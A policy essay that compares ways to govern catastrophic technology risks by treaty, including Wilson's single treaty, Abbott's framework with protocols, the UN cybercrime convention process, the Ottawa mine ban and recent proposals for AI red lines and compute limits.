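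The technologies also need different kinds of verification. Laboratory inspectors look at air filters, waste treatment and training records. AI evaluators need access to the model, a lot of computing power and strong security. Observers could use aircraft and satellites to detect large-scale spraying in the stratosphere, without entering anyone's premises. A common inspectorate would in practice consist of three teams whose work has little in common.

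Wilson's point is stronger for new dangers, such as mirror bacteria, which scientists warned about more than a decade after he wrote. Governments could add a technology to a general treaty faster than they could negotiate a new one. How much faster depends on the procedure. Wilson proposed that a body of experts draft the change and that a simple or two-thirds majority of the parties make it binding on all of them. He cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a model, but its majority rule applies only to chemicals that the protocol already covers. Wilson's procedure would go well beyond that, and governments would have good reason to stay out if they could not predict which of their industries the others would vote to regulate.

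Wilson feared that reckless states would gain a monopoly over dangerous technologies, and that competing countries would sacrifice safety for speed. Both concerns support wide membership, but separate worldwide treaties on viruses and AI would address them as well as a single treaty covering both.

A single treaty would also tie unrelated bargains together. This can help, because a country that gains nothing from limits on AI might accept them in return for vaccines. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, worked partly this way, with poorer countries accepting rules on patents in the hope of selling more textiles and farm goods. But the talks were slow. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, note that the 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in tariffs, whereas 19 countries had agreed on a 26% cut in eight months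 in 1947. The comparison is a little unfair, since the later talks covered much more than tariffs. Still, every added subject gives another group of countries a reason to hold out. The dispute over vaccine sharing already delays the Pandemic Agreement's duties on laboratory safety, and in a single treaty it could delay the rules on AI too.

Treaty fatigue is the best argument on Wilson's side. Cihon and colleagues describe "treaty congestion" in environmental law, where hundreds of agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff, and poorer governments cannot afford to take part in all of them. One treaty would cost them less than four. But governments can save much of this money without merging the treaties. For example, the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and chemicals share a secretariat but have separate rules and different parties.

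### What Wilson's treaty would contain

The main obligation would be a duty of precaution. Wilson distinguished three forms of it in existing treaties:

- The climate convention says that states should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but does not make them act.
- A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows states to restrict trade as a precaution, so some countries are stricter than others.
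- CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, requires its parties to act in a species' best interest when they are unsure.

Wilson wanted the third form. Once experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology, every party would have to regulate it, and its developers would have to rebut the concern before continuing. For risks that nobody could estimate, states would take affordable steps against the worst case. They might require a failsafe in any superintelligent AI with control over weapons, or restrict the synthesis of certain lethal viruses until experts had shown that a vaccine worked.

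The body of experts would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public. Wilson took the US Environmental Protection Agency as one possible model. The experts could demand permits, set laboratory rules, ban technologies and punish violators, though a majority or two thirds of the parties could overrule them. Countries would set up "science courts" to review disputes, or create an international court that accepted cases from citizens, as the European Court of Human Rights does. Wilson also proposed compulsory registration of some laboratories, a code of conduct for scientists and controls on what they publish.

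Registering laboratories is a modest demand, and many governments already do it. Giving experts the power to ban research in every member country is a much larger demand, and countries with large research industries would probably refuse it or insist on a right to opt out, which would defeat Wilson's aim of uniform rules.

### A framework with protocols

Kenneth Abbott, a law professor at Arizona State University, expected governments to accept much less. In *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation* (2011), he dismissed direct international regulation as unrealistic, because the world has no legislature and few international bodies can bind companies or researchers. He proposed a framework convention that would coordinate national rules and encourage governments to improve them.

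The convention would be legally binding but contain few specific duties. Its parties would share information about new technologies from the earliest possible stage, assess the risks along with the benefits, and help poorer countries do the same. They would warn one another before adopting rules that might harm other countries' trade. Abbott also suggested some form of precaution, which he thought might be the most controversial item.

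Specific rules would come later:

1. A scientific committee would assess new technologies and advise the parties.
2. When the parties knew enough about a risk, their regular meeting would adopt a protocol on it, by vote if necessary.
3. States that accepted the protocol would hold their own meetings to run it.
4. The parties would update technical details in annexes, without renegotiating the protocol.

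Abbott thought uncertainty was the central problem. Governments do not know what a new technology will do, their citizens disagree about whether it is acceptable, and politicians cannot tell who will oppose a rule. A framework lets governments begin cooperating before they settle any of this. He also wanted national regulators to deal with one another directly, as American and European drug agencies have done, instead of leaving everything to diplomats. The government institutes that test AI models could work together in the same way.

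The framework could remain without protocols for years. Governments added the Montreal Protocol to the ozone convention after two years, but took five to add the Kyoto Protocol to the climate convention of 1992, and Kyoto then took more than seven years to enter into force. A 13-year wait for the first limits would be too long for AI. Negotiators could avoid it by adopting the first protocols together with the framework. The 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, under which governments are now discussing autonomous weapons, began with three protocols, and each state had to accept at least two. This approach gives states some choice but prevents them from joining without accepting any rules.

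Abbott set three tests for a host: its members should include all the essential parties, it should have experience with the kind of instruments the treaty will use, and its principles should be compatible with the treaty's aims. He preferred the OECD to UNESCO, which he considered too focused on culture and human rights and too controversial among rich countries. He admitted that the OECD had done more to promote innovation than to control its risks, but did not think this disqualified it.

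His case for the OECD has weakened since then. When he wrote, Russia was negotiating to join and the organisation had offered China closer ties "with a view to possible membership", but neither is a member today. UNESCO now has a similar weakness, because the United States leaves at the end of December 2026.

### Sharing the protocols among hosts

Abbott had one host in mind, but his design doesn't require one. Each protocol would have its own meeting of parties and could have its own committees, so each could also have its own host. The framework would need a clause allowing its parties to make agreements with other organisations. The climate and biodiversity conventions both have such a clause. The table shows one possible way to divide the protocols among hosts.

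| Instrument | Main duty | Possible host | The host's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | Share information and look for new dangers | UN Secretariat, after adoption by the General Assembly | Meetings, records, a small scientific staff |
| Laboratory protocol | License laboratories and report accidents | WHO | Safety standards and accident reports |
| AI protocol | Notify and test powerful models | OECD, for the test methods only | Comparing evaluators' results |
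| Geoengineering protocol | Notify and assess outdoor experiments | UNEP | Environmental assessments |

The OECD would do technical work under contract, and the AI protocol's meeting of parties would approve the tests. China would have a vote in that meeting, though it has none in the OECD. It might still distrust results from an organisation that it cannot join without the consent of every member, including the United States. The parties could reduce this distrust by letting a Chinese institute run some of the comparisons.

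Only parties to the biodiversity convention can join its protocols, so the United States would have to join the convention before it could join the Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms. A similar clause in the new framework would bar a state that rejected the framework from joining the AI protocol. Negotiators would do better to leave the clause out, although the protocols would then be almost independent treaties.

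The framework would also have to settle overlaps between protocols. If a company found that its model could design a dangerous virus, the AI secretariat would hear about it first, but WHO would know which laboratories to warn. It would be simple to write a duty to pass on such warnings, but harder to decide which protocol prevails when two conflict.

### Research on scattered governance

Treaties sometimes conflict. Cihon and colleagues give the example of HFCs, climate-warming chemicals that countries adopted to protect the ozone layer while other negotiators were trying to slow climate change. No institution had the authority to settle the conflict, and governments did not address it until the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

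In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the institutions that deal with eight kinds of hazard, including pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. They defined a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of the world's population. They found a good deal of law on nuclear weapons and climate change, usually with weak enforcement, and almost none on solar geoengineering or catastrophic uses of AI. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to these risks or to look for new ones. The survey was written in 2019, so its account of AI omits everything governments have done since, but there is still no such body today.

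Some of their cases show that scattered arrangements can work. Space agencies and research institutes do most of the work on asteroids, under little binding law, and report to a UN committee on outer space. They share data openly and have a reasonable system for detecting objects and planning how to deflect them. Cooperation is easy because every country wants the same outcome and no industry profits from asteroid strikes, whereas AI and virus research are much more contentious.

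Governments also do not match their effort to the size of the risk. Rhodes and Kemp put the frequency of super-volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years, and that of globally catastrophic asteroid impacts at one every several hundred thousand years. Yet the arrangements for volcanoes are weaker than those for asteroids, with no standard international alert levels and no organisation in charge. A body that compared risks might notice this imbalance.

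An asteroid, a giant eruption and a nuclear war could all darken the sky and ruin harvests, so countries need similar food reserves and emergency plans for each. This suggests a narrower version of Wilson's idea, in which governments could sensibly combine the search for new dangers and the planning for disasters but keep separate rules for preventing each disaster.

Cihon and colleagues found arguments for and against a central body to govern AI. It would make participation cheaper and have more authority. They cite the WTO as an example of such authority, since environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. But a central body takes years to create and may be hard to change. It would also probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership.

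Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than scattered governance, but a badly designed one could be worse. They advised watching whether the existing institutions organised themselves. Nearly seven years later, the institutions have done so only in part. UNESCO and the ITU now share the secretariat of the UN's AI Dialogue, but a company's voluntary report to the OECD does not fulfil the company's duties under the EU's AI Act, and the American and Chinese governments run their incident channel separately from the OECD and the EU.

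### Routes outside the four bodies

Governments could also negotiate without WHO, UNESCO, UNEP or the OECD in charge. Each of the main alternatives would avoid some of the four bodies' limits but share others.

| Route | Limits it removes | Limits it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Narrow mandates; missing members | No technical staff or inspectors; states must still ratify |
| UN Economic and Social Council | Narrow mandates | Few members vote; the General Assembly must still act |
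| Conference of willing states | Narrow mandates; obstruction by opponents | Powerful states may stay away; no permanent staff |
| New organisation | Narrow mandates; lack of specialists and inspection rights | Depends on the same governments for consent and money |

### The General Assembly and the cybercrime convention

The UN's convention on cybercrime shows how the General Assembly can produce a treaty on a fast-moving technology when governments disagree from the outset. Russia promoted the idea, and many Western countries opposed it. In 2019, a General Assembly committee voted 88 to 58 to begin talks, with 34 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019) passed the final vote that December by a narrower margin, 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions. The support of 41% of the UN's members was therefore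 enough to open the talks, which would never have begun in a body that required consensus.

A second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), set the procedure. A committee open to all members would hold at least six sessions of ten days each, in New York and Vienna, starting in January 2022. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) would supply the staff. If the committee could not reach consensus on a matter of substance, two thirds of the members present and voting could decide. According to the United Nations, one delegate told the Assembly that this meant no single country could block the text.

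The opponents still took part in the talks. Australia and the United States had voted against them in 2019, yet each supplied one of the committee's 13 vice-chairs. Once a treaty seems likely, a sceptical government can usually protect its interests better by joining the negotiations than by staying out.

The committee missed its first deadline and met again from 29 July to 9 August 2024. At the end of that session, Iran objected to several provisions. The UN General Assembly's *Draft report* (2024) says the chair then announced that the committee had exhausted every effort to reach consensus, and the members voted on the provisions one by one. Walker and Oliveira's *The final call* (2024) reports that Iran was trying to remove human rights safeguards and lost every vote. The committee then approved the whole convention without a vote, and the General Assembly did the same on 24 December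 2024 (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

The two-thirds rule probably helped, even though nobody used it on the complete text, because it let the chair put Iran's objections to a vote instead of continuing talks for weeks. Governments also had a practical reason to agree. Walker and Oliveira say many countries mainly wanted to collect and share electronic evidence, and the convention lets them do so for a wide range of crimes. A treaty limiting AI development would give governments much less that they could use immediately.

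The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 it had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States has not signed. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three ratifying states as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. All three rejected the clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, and Qatar also rejected three articles that it considered contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation. Even after a treaty text is adopted by a UN vote, states can exclude parts of it when they ratify.

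The General Assembly also instructed the committee to negotiate a protocol, and governments are proposing new crimes before the convention has taken effect. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, criminal uses of AI and, in a catch-all clause, other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial harm through computer systems. Governments could also use such broad wording against critics.

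The European Union, Norway, Britain and New Zealand want evidence of a need first. Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a gap. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention does not depend on any particular technology, so it can already apply to a crime committed with AI. It could help police pursue someone who used AI to attack a power grid, but it works mainly by punishing people after a crime and does not require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

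Supporters of an AI safety treaty face a similar risk. If they open talks in the General Assembly by majority vote, they could lose control of the subject, because governments more interested in censorship than in catastrophic risks would have the same right to propose text. A precise mandate would reduce this risk, as would leaving any protocol until the parties have some experience of the treaty.

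### The Economic and Social Council

The UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to draft conventions for the General Assembly and to call conferences on economic, social, health and related matters. These matters cover most civilian uses of biotechnology and AI. Wilson and Baum suggested that the Council set up a body to draft the treaty, as it had set up the UN Forum on Forests to work towards a legal framework for forests.

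The Council's record on forests is discouraging. It created the Forum on Forests in 2000, and governments there agreed on a non-binding instrument in 2007 but have never concluded a treaty. The Council has only 54 elected members, so most countries would have no vote on a draft. The General Assembly could also reopen whatever the Council sent it. Campaign groups would gain less from talks at the Council than Wilson and Baum hoped, because the General Assembly also let groups with consultative status at the Council attend the cybercrime talks. The Council is better suited to preparing a study, perhaps through its Commission on Science and Technology for Development, than to running negotiations.

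### A conference of willing states

States that want a treaty can also negotiate it among themselves. In October 1996, after talks among a wider group had produced only partial limits on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited governments to agree on a ban by the end of the following year. More than 120 states signed the ban in Ottawa in December 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. The process took less than two and a half years, compared with eight and a half for the mercury treaty. The UN Secretary-General agreed to act as depositary even though no UN organ had called the conference, so the general policy against doing so allows exceptions.

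The fast negotiations produced a mine ban that the United States, Russia, China and India never joined. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice to leave because they feared a Russian attack. The ban still does a lot of good, since mines mostly harm people in the country where soldiers lay them, and each party can clear its own land. But a pathogen or an AI system in a country outside a treaty on catastrophic risks could harm every party to it.

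Weakening a treaty so that reluctant powers will join has its own risks. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal duties light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States joined and later withdrew, but the duties stayed light for everyone. Cihon and colleagues suggest that states could instead divide a subject into several smaller treaties, so that a major power might accept one or two. For military AI, one treaty could set testing standards for autonomous weapons and another could cover liability.

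A conference of willing states is therefore a good way to write strict rules if the right states take part. For AI, those are the United States and China. For risky virus research, a few dozen countries with advanced laboratories would be enough to start, and they could pay WHO to provide technical advice without making it the host.

### A new organisation

Besides IUCN, Wilson and Baum's models for a new body included the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management. It brought governments, companies and campaign groups together and took up nanotechnology as a new concern. It was flexible partly because it was voluntary. A new voluntary framework replaced it in 2023.

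Governments can create an organisation quickly when it demands little of them. In January 2009, 75 states signed the statute of the International Renewable Energy Agency, and the statute entered into force eighteen months later. But the agency only gives advice and promotes a popular technology. An organisation with power to inspect laboratories or AI companies would meet far more resistance.

Cihon and colleagues write that such negotiations tend to take longer when a few states have much more at stake than the rest and when companies know far more than governments do. Both are true of AI. They also warn that industry could influence one central body more easily than many scattered ones, though they accept that powerful groups are better able to send people to every forum. A public failure could make governments reluctant to try again. The organisation's founders could keep it from becoming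 outdated by requiring periodic renegotiation or giving some rules an expiry date.

### Proposals for AI since 2025

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. The Chinese government presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help poorer countries benefit from AI. That would appeal to the many governments that put capacity-building first at the UN's AI Dialogue. The organisation would do little about dangerous models unless its members also agreed on tests, and it would have difficulty attracting the United States if it were based in China.

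Two months later, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other prominent people called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Their examples included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, supported the call. It left governments free to choose the forum. With less than a month until the deadline, governments have not agreed on a worldwide set of red lines.

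Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor large groups of advanced chips. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every six months, runs under the limit could match the abilities that now require California's threshold in a little over three years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips. The agreement would need a new inspectorate and the consent of both governments, whose talks on AI have produced nothing close to such limits.
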